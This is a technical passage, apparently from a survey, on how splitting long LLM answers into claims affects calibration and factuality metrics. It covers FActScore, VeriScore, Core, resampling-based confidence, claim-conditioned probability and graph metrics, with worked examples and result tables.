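The new ECE is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.12$. For AUROC, the 79 true and 21 false claims now make 1,659 pairs. In 840 pairs the true claim is trivial and scores higher, and the other 819 are ties, so the AUROC is $(840 + 409.5)/1659 \approx 0.75$. Every measure has improved, but a reader still can't use the scores to decide which awards to doubt.

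Trivial claims can hide even more overconfidence if their own scores are too low. If the model gave them 0.85 as well, all 100 claims would fall into one bin with a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.79. The ECE would be only 0.06, because underconfidence on the trivial claims would cancel half of the remaining error.

### Claims the answer never made

A decomposer can also return claims that are not in the text. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and the decomposer adds five invented claims, one of which happens to be true. Accuracy drops from 80% to 77.1% (81 out of 105). If every claim has a confidence of 0.8, the invented claims alone raise the ECE from zero to 0.029.

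Invented claims can also make a confidence measure look better. Suppose the measure gives each of the five invented claims a confidence of 0.2, perhaps because no resampled answer mentions them. One of the five is true, so the ECE stays at zero. AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.58 because the measure detects some of the decomposer's mistakes, even though it detects none of the model's.

Sometimes the decomposer replaces a false statement with a true one. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes an answer that gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the decomposer writes the correct date instead, the claim passes the check and the model gets credit for something it got wrong.

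In the earlier comparison of decomposers, the source sentence supported 94% to 98% of the claims from the prompted methods but only 86% of those from PredPatt, the rule-based extractor. PredPatt produced the claim "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees.

The rate also depended on which model wrote the biography. For PredPatt it ranged from 72.6% on text by the larger Vicuna model to 93.7% on text by the largest Alpaca, and for the finest-grained prompt it ranged from 88.9% to 98.7%. A comparison that uses one decomposer for every model can therefore still be unfair, because the decomposer may invent more claims for some models than for others.

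The table shows how the average FActScore changed when Wanner and colleagues filtered out claims that the source sentence doesn't support. The last column is a rough upper limit, calculated from the published averages, on what the filter could achieve if every discarded claim were false and all claims counted equally.

| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Claims discarded | FActScore before | FActScore after | Rough ceiling |
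|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 0.2 | 33.0% | 37.2% | 33.3% |
| Original FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 0.9 | 35.3% | 38.0% | 36.3% |
| Finest-grained prompt | 43.5 | 1.2 | 33.0% | 35.6% | 33.9% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 4.0 | 24.1% | 27.6% | 27.4% |

All four scores rose above the ceiling, so the number of discarded claims cannot alone explain the whole increase. FActScore averages over biographies, so an answer with two claims has as much weight as one with fifty. The data also include refusals, in which a model says it has no information about the person, and the decomposers turned these into claims too. Discarding the few claims from a refusal can completely change that answer's score or remove the answer from the average. With the original prompt, ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2% to 59.9%, while the smallest Alpaca model's score went from 36.9% to 36.8%. Refusals probably account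 for part of this difference, and it would be safer to remove them before decomposition.

When the decomposer adds context, the filter could discard good claims if it checks them only against their source sentences. For example, "Lena Varga won the medal" doesn't follow from "She won the medal" alone. Comparing each claim with the whole answer avoids this problem.

Bouchard and colleagues compared claims with the whole answer. Two of the researchers read 15 answers, three from the biographies and three from each of the four science and geography categories, along with the 410 claims that Gemini-2.5-Flash had extracted from them. They found that one claim misstated the answer and 13 were correct but needed context to make sense. Three claims made in the answers were missing from the extracted set.

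That is an error rate of 0.2% for invented or distorted claims, far below the rates in the older comparison. The decomposer here was a newer model, and people judged its claims. The older comparison used a 7-billion-parameter Llama as the judge, which may have rejected some valid claims. But the newer sample has only 15 answers, so it may not include a bad case if the decomposer mainly fails on unusual answers.

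### When missing claims matter

Three missing claims is a low count, but it may depend on how people looked for them. For *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), people listed the claims in groups of tweets about US elections and the football World Cup, then matched their list with the model's. The model's list had no match for 37% to 52% of the human claims, depending on the dataset and the version of the pipeline, although 87% to 89% of the claims it did extract were in the tweets. These rates don't carry over to splitting up one biography, which is a different task from summarizing many short, informal posts. But writing a list independently is a harder test than reading a finished list and looking for gaps.

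Automated counts of missing claims can also be lower when an extractor produces longer claims, because there are fewer separate pieces to miss. *VeriFact* (2025) used GPT-4o to look for facts that extraction methods had missed. The average number was 1.22 with SAFE and 0.76 with the paper's new method. FActScore's extractor also had a relatively low count, which *VeriFact* attributes to its coarser facts.

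Even a large number of missing claims need not bias calibration. Let $m$ be the share of claims that are missing, $g_{\text{kept}}$ the average of confidence minus correctness for the claims on the list, and $g_{\text{missing}}$ the same average for the others. The gap for the full set is

$$g_{\text{all}} = (1-m)\,g_{\text{kept}} + m\,g_{\text{missing}},$$

so the error from looking only at the list is

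$$g_{\text{kept}} - g_{\text{all}} = m\,(g_{\text{kept}} - g_{\text{missing}}).$$

Missing claims don't bias the measured gap between confidence and accuracy if the missed and extracted claims have the same gap. Losing 40 of 100 claims at random, for example, makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Suppose instead that all 100 claims have a confidence of 0.8, and the decomposer misses 20 difficult ones, of which only eight are true. If 64 of the other 80 are true, their accuracy is 80% and the measured gap is zero. Across all 100 claims, however, accuracy is 72%, so the model is overconfident by 0.08.

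Calibration compares truth with confidence at each score, so the exact condition is stricter:

$$P(y_i = 1 \mid f(c_i) = \beta,\ \text{kept}) = P(y_i = 1 \mid f(c_i) = \beta) \quad \text{for every } \beta.$$

Missing claims leave the measured accuracy at each score unchanged only if they are true as often as the other claims with that score. Even then, the ECE can change if a larger share of claims is missing at some scores than at others. For example, if a model is well calibrated at 0.9 and overconfident at 0.5, a decomposer that misses mostly 0.5 claims will lower the ECE.

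Missing claims may often differ from the extracted ones. Decomposers extract names and birthplaces more easily than statements that one event caused another or set a precedent for it. Models may also be wrong more often about such connections. Nobody seems to have measured the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for missed claims, so the size and direction of the resulting bias are unknown.

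### Keeping only claims that someone can check

Some extractors leave out many claims on purpose. FActScore and SAFE instead extract everything, which works for biographies but not for answers that mix facts with advice, opinions and comparisons. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) describe a text that likens the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. SAFE turned this comparison into a claim to verify. It also extracted "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV".

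If a verifier marks opinions as unsupported, they lower the accuracy against which confidence is compared. For example, if a model assigns a confidence of 0.75 to 80 factual claims and 60 of them are true, its ECE is zero. Adding 20 opinions with the same confidence, all marked unsupported, raises the ECE to 0.15, although the model is no less reliable about facts.

VeriScore defines a "verifiable" claim as one that describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or identity are needed to pick it out. *VeriFastScore* (2025) adds that reliable external sources should be able to settle whether the claim is true. The extraction prompt gives the model one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after it, and an instruction to ignore opinions, advice and fiction.

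The number of claims that remain varies greatly with the kind of text. From responses by GPT-4, the method extracted the following number of claims per sentence:

| Kind of text | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Creative stories | 0.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot conversations | 0.92 |
| Explanations for laypeople | 1.71 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of recent nonfiction books | 2.31 |

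If researchers pool claims from all of these sources, the calibration figure will mostly reflect the fact-heavy texts, because a hundred sentences of nonfiction contribute 231 claims and the same number of sentences from stories contribute three.

Song and colleagues asked three raters to compare VeriScore's and SAFE's claim lists for 120 items and choose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and called 19 of those preferences marginal. This shows that VeriScore's filter removes unverifiable content, but it is weaker evidence of how much verifiable content the filter removes by mistake. In the test by Metropolitansky and Larson described earlier, VeriScore left out 44% of the verifiable information.

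Filtering for verifiability doesn't guarantee that the evidence will settle a claim. Annotators compared 320 extracted claims with Google results and found 176 supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive, usually because no result addressed some part of the claim. Song and colleagues count the inconclusive claims as unsupported, which gives an accuracy of 55%. Leaving them out would give 176 out of 185, or 95%. An average confidence of 0.95 would look 40 points too high under the first rule and about right under the second.

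Leaving out inconclusive claims is risky because whether a claim is dropped depends on the evidence found for it. Invented facts are unlikely to appear in search results, so they are more likely than true facts to be inconclusive. Filtering claims only by type, such as opinion or historical fact, is safer. The result still applies only to the types kept, but the filter is less likely to favour true claims over false ones.

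VeriScore combines accuracy with a reward for saying enough. If an answer has $|C|$ claims and $S$ of them have support, then

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R = \min\!\Big(\frac{S}{K},\,1\Big), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$K$ is the number of claims that an answer needs for full marks on $R$, and the score is zero if no claim has support. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims extracted from the answers in a domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as its main measure, sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims. For the same set of answers, this median is never larger than the median number of extracted claims, so an answer can get a higher score even though both measures are called VeriScore.

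The formula penalizes short answers, but it doesn't prevent padding with trivial claims. Suppose $K$ is 24 and an answer has 20 claims, 12 of them supported. Then $P = 0.6$, $R = 0.5$ and $F_1@K = 0.55$. Adding 12 trivial claims that pass the check raises $P$ to 0.75, $R$ to 1 and $F_1@K$ to 0.86. The extraction step therefore has to exclude trivial claims, but "Lena Varga was a person" might get through because it arguably describes a state that a source could confirm.

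### How Core removes trivial claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that padding can give useless biographies a high FActScore. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, to write two kinds of such biographies. One kind consists of statements true of almost anybody, such as that the person exists, can move and has certain abilities. The other repeatedly paraphrases an easy fact, such as the person's nationality. GPT-2's biographies of the first kind had a FActScore of 82%, compared with 54% for ordinary biographies by Mistral.

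Their remedy, Core, sits between the decomposer and the verifier and chooses which claims to check:

1. An inference model tests whether each claim follows from the passage it came from.
2. The same model compares every pair of claims in the answer and records whether either implies the other.
3. Each claim receives a weight for how informative it is.
4. An optimizer selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, subject to two constraints.

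With $x_i = 1$ if claim $i$ is selected and $x_i = 0$ if not, and $w_i$ as its weight, the optimization problem is

$$\max_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i x_i \le 0, \qquad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if either claim implies the other.}$$

The constraint on pairs removes repeated claims. "Varga was Hungarian" and "Varga came from Hungary" imply each other, so at most one can stay.

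The other constraint limits invented claims. It sets a minimum share $p$ of claims that must be faithful, meaning that they follow from their passage. The value of $p_i$ is $p - 1$ for a faithful claim and $p$ for an unfaithful one. With $p = 0.9$, each faithful claim contributes $-0.1$ and each unfaithful one $+0.9$, so the optimizer must select at least nine faithful claims for every unfaithful one.

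The weights matter because the constraints alone don't determine which of several overlapping claims is best. If a text says that Michael Collins was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, a decomposer may return that claim together with "Michael Collins was a pilot". With equal weights, the optimizer could keep either. Core instead measures how surprising a claim would be to someone who knew only a list $H$ of bland statements about the topic:

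$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\big(-\log P(c \mid h)\big).$$

For biographies, $H$ contains bland statements, such as that the person exists or breathes. A model trained to estimate the probability of one sentence given another supplies $P(c \mid h)$. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.69, and a probability of 0.001 gives a weight of 6.9. A claim that follows from one of the bland statements has a weight of zero, and Core subtracts a small amount from every weight so that the optimizer drops such claims.

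The table shows the results for biographies with two of the scoring methods.

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

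GPT-2 gained little from repetition, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact before it can benefit from repeating it. By contrast, a model can state that a person exists without any information about that person.

Jiang and colleagues also damaged good biographies by changing each supported claim to a false one with a probability of one half. They then merged the claims back into a text and appended useless sentences. Fewer than ten such sentences were enough for the damaged text to score higher than the original on FActScore, but it never did so with Core.

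Removing the 40 trivial claims in the opening example would restore the ECE of 0.20 and the AUROC of 0.50. But Jiang and colleagues did not collect confidence scores, so the effect on real calibration figures is unknown. The effect may be modest for ordinary biographies, where Core lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 5.6 points across three scoring methods. On medical questions, Core lowered the score of ordinary text from 83.4% to 71.3%.

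Part of that drop may be due to claim size rather than padding. Core also tends to keep the most informative of several overlapping claims, and more informative claims have more ways to be wrong. It selects one large claim over its two parts whenever the large claim's probability is lower than the product of the parts' probabilities.

Writing the list of bland statements also takes judgement. The published list for biographies includes "is famous" and "is a star", which are false of most people. If an answer wrongly calls an obscure chemist famous, Core drops the claim as empty and the error isn't counted. Different researchers could reasonably write different lists and get different accuracies.

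### One error counted several times

Splitting a text can produce repeated claims even when the text wasn't written to raise its score. SAFE split a passage about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Each claim after the first includes most of the one before. Wanner and colleagues found the same pattern in decompositions by the original FActScore prompt, and the prompt's own demonstrations also contain it.

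In the finer list for Lena Varga, a single mistake by the model can make one claim false or several. A wrong year makes one claim false, but if she never won the medal, three are false.

Counting the same error more than once biases calibration estimates only if true and false information repeat at different rates. Suppose a model mentions ten awards with a confidence of 0.8 each, and eight of them are real. Its confidence matches its accuracy, and would still match if every award were counted twice.

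| Claims per real award | Claims per false award | True claims | Accuracy | Gap from a confidence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 24 of 30 | 80% | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 of 14 | 57% | 0.23 too high |
| 3 | 1 | 24 of 26 | 92% | 0.12 too low |

The model's confidence in each award is perfectly calibrated in every row. Either imbalance seems possible in practice. A model may give more details about a real award, or it may invent a year, a reason and a ceremony for a false one.

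Even when the rates are equal, 30 claims about ten awards provide less evidence than 30 unrelated claims. The same applies to any claims from one answer. Many of the claims about Varga will be wrong together if the model mixes her up with another chemist, and most will be right if it has good information about her.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of how much this matters. If each answer contains $k$ claims and the correlation between the errors of two claims from the same answer is $\rho$, then $n$ claims are worth about

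$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 500 answers with 20 claims each and a correlation of 0.2, 10,000 claims are worth about 2,080. At an accuracy of 70%, treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.9 percentage points, when it should be about ±2.0. A difference of 1.5 points between two decomposers could then look like a finding when it is only noise.

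Researchers can avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling whole answers. They draw 500 answers at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, keep all the claims in each answer they draw, and recompute the ECE or AUROC. They repeat this a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the data contain several answers to the same question, they should resample questions instead. The resulting interval reflects the amount of evidence, but resampling doesn't correct the bias in the last two rows of the award table, because each answer drawn still contains its repeated claims.

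### Equal weights or relevance weights

Removing trivial claims amounts to giving them a weight of zero and everything else a weight of one. One could instead let important claims count for more than minor ones. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, argue that calibration should take into account how relevant a fact is to the question. For an answer with $M$ facts, they compare the average confidence with

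$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} y_j\, r_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if fact $j$ is correct and $r_j$ is its relevance. They then sort answers into bins and calculate the ECE from these averages.

Relevance is worth considering because, if someone asks what Varga discovered, the model's confidence in her discovery matters more than its confidence in her birthplace. If every claim counts equally, a model could look well calibrated because it is reliable about a dozen background facts, even if it is badly overconfident about the claim that answers the question.

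Multiplying correctness by relevance changes what confidence means, though. Suppose an answer correctly gives Varga's discovery, its year and her birthplace, each with a confidence of 0.9. If the birthplace has a relevance of zero and the other two have a relevance of one, the average target is 0.67, and the model looks overconfident by 0.23. To match the target, it would have to give a low score to a statement it rightly believes. This would mislead a user who reads confidence as the probability that a statement is true.

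Putting the weight on the whole gap between confidence and correctness avoids this:

$$\frac{\sum_j r_j\,\big(f(c_j) - y_j\big)}{\sum_j r_j}.$$

In the example, this gives $-0.1$, which correctly shows slight underconfidence about the two relevant facts and leaves out the birthplace. Applying the same weights within each bin gives a weighted ECE, which equals the ordinary ECE when all the weights are equal.

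The experiments by Yuan and colleagues don't settle whether relevance weights are useful. They tested five models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 families on two sets of questions and concluded that their measure is stricter than ordinary response-level calibration. But with stated ratings and resampling, the new measure gave a lower error than the ordinary one in 13 of 20 comparisons. It did separate the models more clearly on LongFact, where the variance of their errors for stated ratings was 0.0025, against 0.0006 for the ordinary measure. On the other dataset, the variances were nearly the same (0.0040 and 0.0043). The two measures also differ in whether the model rates single facts or the whole response, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of relevance. Errors in opposite directions can still cancel in the new measure because it averages over each answer before binning.

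Equal weights are easy to reproduce and don't require another model to judge relevance, a task Yuan and colleagues gave to a pipeline based on language models. Relevance also depends on the reader. A historian may care most about the year of Varga's medal and a chemist about her catalysts, while an editor checking the whole text needs every claim to be right. Equal weights are better for the editor, as long as the list doesn't repeat facts. Relevance weights wouldn't fix repetition, because three overlapping claims about the medal could all be highly relevant.

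Weights may be easier to justify for completeness than for accuracy. *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts claims with VeriScore's procedure and measures accuracy as the share of claims that are supported, counting each claim equally. But when it measures completeness, or how many of the facts that belong in an answer appear there, it gives core biographical details more weight than peripheral ones. Omitting a birthplace therefore lowers the completeness score less than omitting a discovery.

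## How each confidence measure reacts to the way a claim is written

The wording of a claim affects its confidence score even after researchers settle which claims to count. The size and direction of the effect depend on how they obtain the score. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* found that, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on WildHallu, several pairs of confidence measures correlated only weakly on single claims and more strongly on whole answers. A change of wording that lowers one score can therefore leave another unchanged.

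### Silence in resampled answers

The two resampling measures introduced earlier differ in how they treat new answers that don't mention the claim. If $K_s$ of $K$ answers support it and $K_c$ contradict it, the scores are:

$$\text{silence counts against the claim: } \frac{K_s}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{silence ignored: } \frac{K_s}{K_s + K_c}$$

In an invented example, 14 of 20 new answers about Lena Varga mention the Brandt Medal, but not all of those 14 give a year or a reason.

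| Claim | Support | Contradict | Silent | Silence counts against | Silence ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She won the Brandt Medal | 14 | 0 | 6 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| She won it in 1962 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| She won it for her early work on catalysts | 5 | 1 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| She won it in 1962 for her early work on catalysts | 3 | 3 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With each detail added to a claim, some answers that supported it now neither support nor contradict it. For example, an answer that confirms the year but gives no reason supports the second claim but neither supports nor contradicts the fourth. The first formula can give a true detail a score of 0.25 just because a short biography leaves it out. The second formula avoids this, but its score for the catalysts is based on only six answers, and the score would be undefined if none of the 20 answers addressed the claim.

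Resampled answers often don't mention a given claim. When Bouchard and colleagues merged the claims from all their resampled biographies, they found 2.6 to 3.2 times as many distinct claims as in the original answer, depending on the model. If the answers are of similar length, the average distinct claim appears in only about 31% to 38% of them. The claims in any one answer will be somewhat more common, because an answer is more likely to include widely repeated claims.

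*Atomic Calibration* tested both formulas on the same claims. The table gives the ECE when responses that don't mention a claim count against it, then when those responses are ignored.

| Model | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.100 → 0.374 | 0.085 → 0.126 | 0.111 → 0.219 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.137 → 0.422 | 0.084 → 0.134 | 0.127 → 0.266 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.109 → 0.417 | 0.063 → 0.116 | 0.095 → 0.210 |

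Ignoring silence also lowers AUROC, from 0.77–0.84 to 0.58–0.66, probably because it leaves most scores close to 1. With silence ignored, Llama 3's Brier score on biographies is 0.373, almost the same as its ECE, and both would equal the share of false claims if every score were exactly 1. Apparently the new answers seldom contradicted an invented detail and more often left it out. Silence therefore helps separate true claims from false ones, even though counting it also lowers the scores of true but minor details.

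The penalty depends on the prompt as well as the claim. Asking for longer biographies would probably lead fewer answers to omit a claim, which would raise the scores without any change to the model. Drawing more answers gives a more precise estimate of how often a claim is mentioned but doesn't make mentions more frequent. In Bouchard and colleagues' experiments, going from one new answer to three raised claim-level AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, and going beyond five typically added less than 0.01.

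Some measures replace the three-way count with probabilities from a language-inference model. Suppose the model assigns a silent answer a 0.06 probability of supporting the claim, 0.04 of contradicting it and 0.90 of doing neither. The entailment score for that answer is 0.06, and the score for not contradicting the claim is 0.96. A third score divides the probability of support by the sum of support and contradiction, which gives $0.06/0.10 = 0.60$. This ratio resembles the formula that ignores silence, but the researcher computes it for each answer and then averages. A silent answer therefore has the same weight in the average as any other answer, although its score depends on two very small probabilities.

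On biography claims, the ratio had an ECE of 0.10–0.18 for four of Bouchard's models and 0.30 for Llama-4, all below the 0.37–0.42 in the table above. The models and their accuracy also differed, so the order of averaging may explain only part of the gap.

Splitting the new answers as well makes confidence depend on wording in another way. Bouchard and colleagues compared each original sentence both with each whole new answer and with only the most similar sentence in it. If a new answer mentions the medal in one sentence and the year in the next, the whole answer supports "She won the medal in 1962", but neither sentence does so alone. On biographies, matching single sentences reduced the AUROC of entailment by 0.03 to 0.09. On the science and geography questions, the two versions differed by at most 0.02.

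### Finding the tokens behind a claim

Token probabilities exist only for the words the model wrote, so a rewritten claim needs to be traced back to the answer. In LitCab, Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to find the shortest segment of the answer that reflects the claim. GPT-3.5 sometimes rephrased the segment, so they then selected the sentence of the answer that shared the longest string with it. Two claims from one sentence can therefore get the same tokens and the same score, even if one is true and the other false.

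The choice of span affects the confidence estimate even when the span is correct. Suppose each word in the sentence about Varga's medal is one token, and the model gave "1962" a probability of 0.3 and every other word 0.95.

| Span | Words | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1962" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "in 1962" | 2 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| "won the Brandt Medal in 1962" | 6 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
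| The whole sentence | 14 | 0.87 | 0.15 |

With the geometric mean, which LitCab uses, doubt about the year has little effect on the score of the longer spans. The score rises as the span grows, although a longer claim is less likely to be entirely true. The product correctly falls as the claim grows, but it also falls for words like "the", which can't make a claim false.

Words that the decomposer added have no probability in the answer. If it wrongly calls Varga Austrian, as in the earlier example, the score doesn't change because the span contains no sign of the mistake. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) matched claims to the answer word by word and kept only those that matched. For the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, about 5% of claims failed because the decomposer either declined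 to respond or used words that were not in the answer. Dropping these claims avoids meaningless scores but leaves them out of the evaluation, and a decomposer that adds more context could cause more to be dropped.

One word can also belong to several claims. "Brandt" appears in every claim about Varga's medal, so uncertainty about the name lowers all their scores. This is reasonable if the uncertainty is about which medal she won, since all the claims depend on that. Shared words are harder to mark for readers. Fadeeva and colleagues mark doubtful text for users, but leave a word unmarked if it belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim.

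The reverse problem arises when an answer expresses one claim in several places. Suppose the model gives "Hungarian" a probability of 0.5 in its first sentence and 0.98 when it repeats the word later. The second figure mostly reflects consistency with the earlier text, so the claim that Varga was Hungarian could look doubtful or nearly certain depending on which mention is scored. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) lists this as an open problem for any method that combines token probabilities with agreement between answers. *DECK* sorts errors by whether a model repeats them across samples and whether it gives their tokens high probability. Its experiments use short answers with one claim each, where finding the span is much easier. For long answers, it lists a second unsolved problem, matching claims across samples that paraphrase or reorder the content.

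### Separating doubt about content from doubt about wording

A low token probability doesn't always mean that the model is unsure of a fact. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty at each word:

- which kind of information comes next, such as a year or a place;
- which of several equivalent words to use, such as "won" or "received";
- what the information is, such as 1962 or 1963.

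Only the last bears directly on whether the claim is true. Their measure, claim-conditioned probability, tries to isolate it. The method takes up to ten likely alternatives for each word and substitutes each into the claim. An inference model then compares the new text with the original. For a word $x_j$ with alternatives $x_j^k$,

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails or contradicts}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}.$$

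The numerator adds up the probabilities of equivalent words, and both the numerator and the denominator exclude alternatives that change the subject. The confidence in a claim is the product of its words' scores, with function words such as "the" set to 1.

Suppose the model wrote "won" when its options were "won" (0.50), "received" (0.30), "declined" (0.05) and "was" (0.15). The first two mean the same here and "was" starts a different statement, so the adjusted probability is $0.80/0.85 = 0.94$. After "in", the options were "1962" (0.30), "1963" (0.20), "Budapest" (0.30) and "recognition" (0.20). Only the years are alternatives to each other, so the adjusted probability of "1962" is $0.30/0.50 = 0.60$. The raw probabilities of the two chosen words multiply to 0.15, while the adjusted ones multiply to 0.56.

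On automatically labeled claims from English biographies written by four models, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.58–0.71, compared with 0.54–0.64 for the plain product of token probabilities. On 100 claims labeled by humans, the AUROCs were 0.78 and 0.67, respectively. Setting the probabilities of function words to 1 contributed about 0.03 to the AUROC of claim-conditioned probability.

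The size of the unit still matters. Normally the inference model compares only the claim's words that precede the word in question. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave it the whole preceding part of the sentence, AUROC fell by more than 0.07, although the token probabilities were identical. The product also still shrinks as claims grow. Ten content words at 0.95 each give 0.60. Fadeeva and colleagues did not measure calibration, so it is unknown whether this shrinkage matches the real fall in accuracy. They argue that calibration is a poor indicator of success at fact-checking and that others could recalibrate the scores afterwards.

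Claim-conditioned probability discards neutral alternatives, much as the second resampling formula discards silent answers. Discarding neutral alternatives improved ranking, but discarding silent answers made it worse, plausibly because a neutral alternative for one word often reflects only the order of the text. For example, the model might write "in Budapest" now and give the year a sentence later. An answer that never gives the year is stronger evidence that the model doesn't reliably know it.

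### Questions made from claims

Asking about a claim directly avoids most of the silence, because the model has to address the point. For each claim in GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each one three more times. They grouped the new answers and the original claim by meaning, putting two in the same group only if each implied the other. The uncertainty is the entropy of the groups,

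$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, averaged over the questions for that claim. Four answers with the same meaning give $H = 0$, a split of three to one gives 0.56, and four different meanings give 1.39.

The grouping rule makes the result depend on how precise the answers are. In a short-answer example, a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the answers fell into separate groups and the method wrongly flagged a correct answer. Asking "In what year did the service launch?" would probably have avoided the problem, but if the decomposer keeps the full date in the claim, the question is likely to be "When?".

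A question can also assume part of the claim it is meant to test. "In what year did Lena Varga win the Brandt Medal?" assumes that she won it. Suppose there is a 75% chance that she did and, if so, an 80% chance that the year was 1962. The claim "She won the medal in 1962" then has a 60% chance of being true. If the model's answers reflect only the 80% chance, about 80% of them will be 1962, and the score will be 20 percentage points too high. A separate question about which medal she won would test whether it was the Brandt Medal.

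Very small claims are also hard to turn into questions that have only one correct answer and don't give it away. Bouchard and colleagues use the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she was also a comedian, writer and presenter, and "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but the question gives it away. The original sentence listed all her professions, so it supports a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", whose answer is the complete list.

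The AUROC figures fit this explanation for biographies. Each is the best result among several ways of comparing the answers.

| Model | Biographies: claims | Biographies: sentences | Science and geography: claims | Science and geography: sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.654 | 0.678 | 0.590 | 0.581 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.644 | 0.669 | 0.557 | 0.549 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.623 | 0.690 | 0.582 | 0.633 |
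| GPT-4o | 0.618 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.593 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.634 | 0.667 | 0.578 | 0.573 |

Questions about sentences did better than questions about claims for all five models on biographies and for two of the five on science and geography, even though sentences are generally harder to rank. Part of the advantage may come from asking two questions per sentence and one per claim. With six answers to each question, the method needs 13 model calls per sentence and 7 per claim, but a biography has about five times as many claims as sentences, so the sentence version needs fewer calls per biography.

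Farquhar's method did better in its original form, which used the larger "factoids", but the two studies used different models and people, so unit size alone may not explain the difference. Larger units also bring back the problem of omission. If one answer lists four of Ryan's professions and another lists five, a strict comparison counts them as different even though everything in both is true.

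How strictly the researcher compares answers can matter as much as the question. Exact matching counts "catalysts" and "her work on catalysts" as different answers. For Gemini-2.5-Flash's biography claims, it gave the ECE of 0.42 reported earlier. A version of Farquhar's entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gave an ECE of 0.16 on the same answers.

### Merging claims in a graph

Resampling normally takes claims from one answer and looks for them in the others. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, a different team from the one that developed Core, decomposed several answers and combined all their claims in a graph. Every answer and every distinct claim is a node, and an edge joins an answer to each claim it supports. The number of edges at a claim, divided by the number of answers, is the ordinary support share. Other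 scores also use the rest of the graph. For a connected graph with node set $V$, the closeness of a claim $v$ is

$$C(v) = \frac{|V|-1}{\sum_{u \in V} d(v,u)},$$

where $d(v,u)$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes. A claim scores highly if it is a short distance from everything else, which can happen when the answers that support it also contain many widely supported claims.

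The graph depends on how well a language model merges equivalent claims. The model adds the lists one at a time and keeps a new claim only if no claim already kept implies it. Because the model checks implication in only one direction, the order of the claims affects which ones it keeps. If "Varga won the medal in 1962" comes first, it already implies "Varga won the medal", so the shorter claim gets no node. In the opposite order, both stay, because the shorter claim doesn't imply the longer one.

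A missed merge can change scores even when the answers stay the same. Suppose four answers all support claim A, and two of them also support claim B. The table shows what happens when A appears once and when it appears as two paraphrases. Bouchard and colleagues rescale closeness so that a claim in every answer scores 1.

| Score | A, listed once | A, listed twice | B, with A once | B, with A twice |
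|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supporting answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
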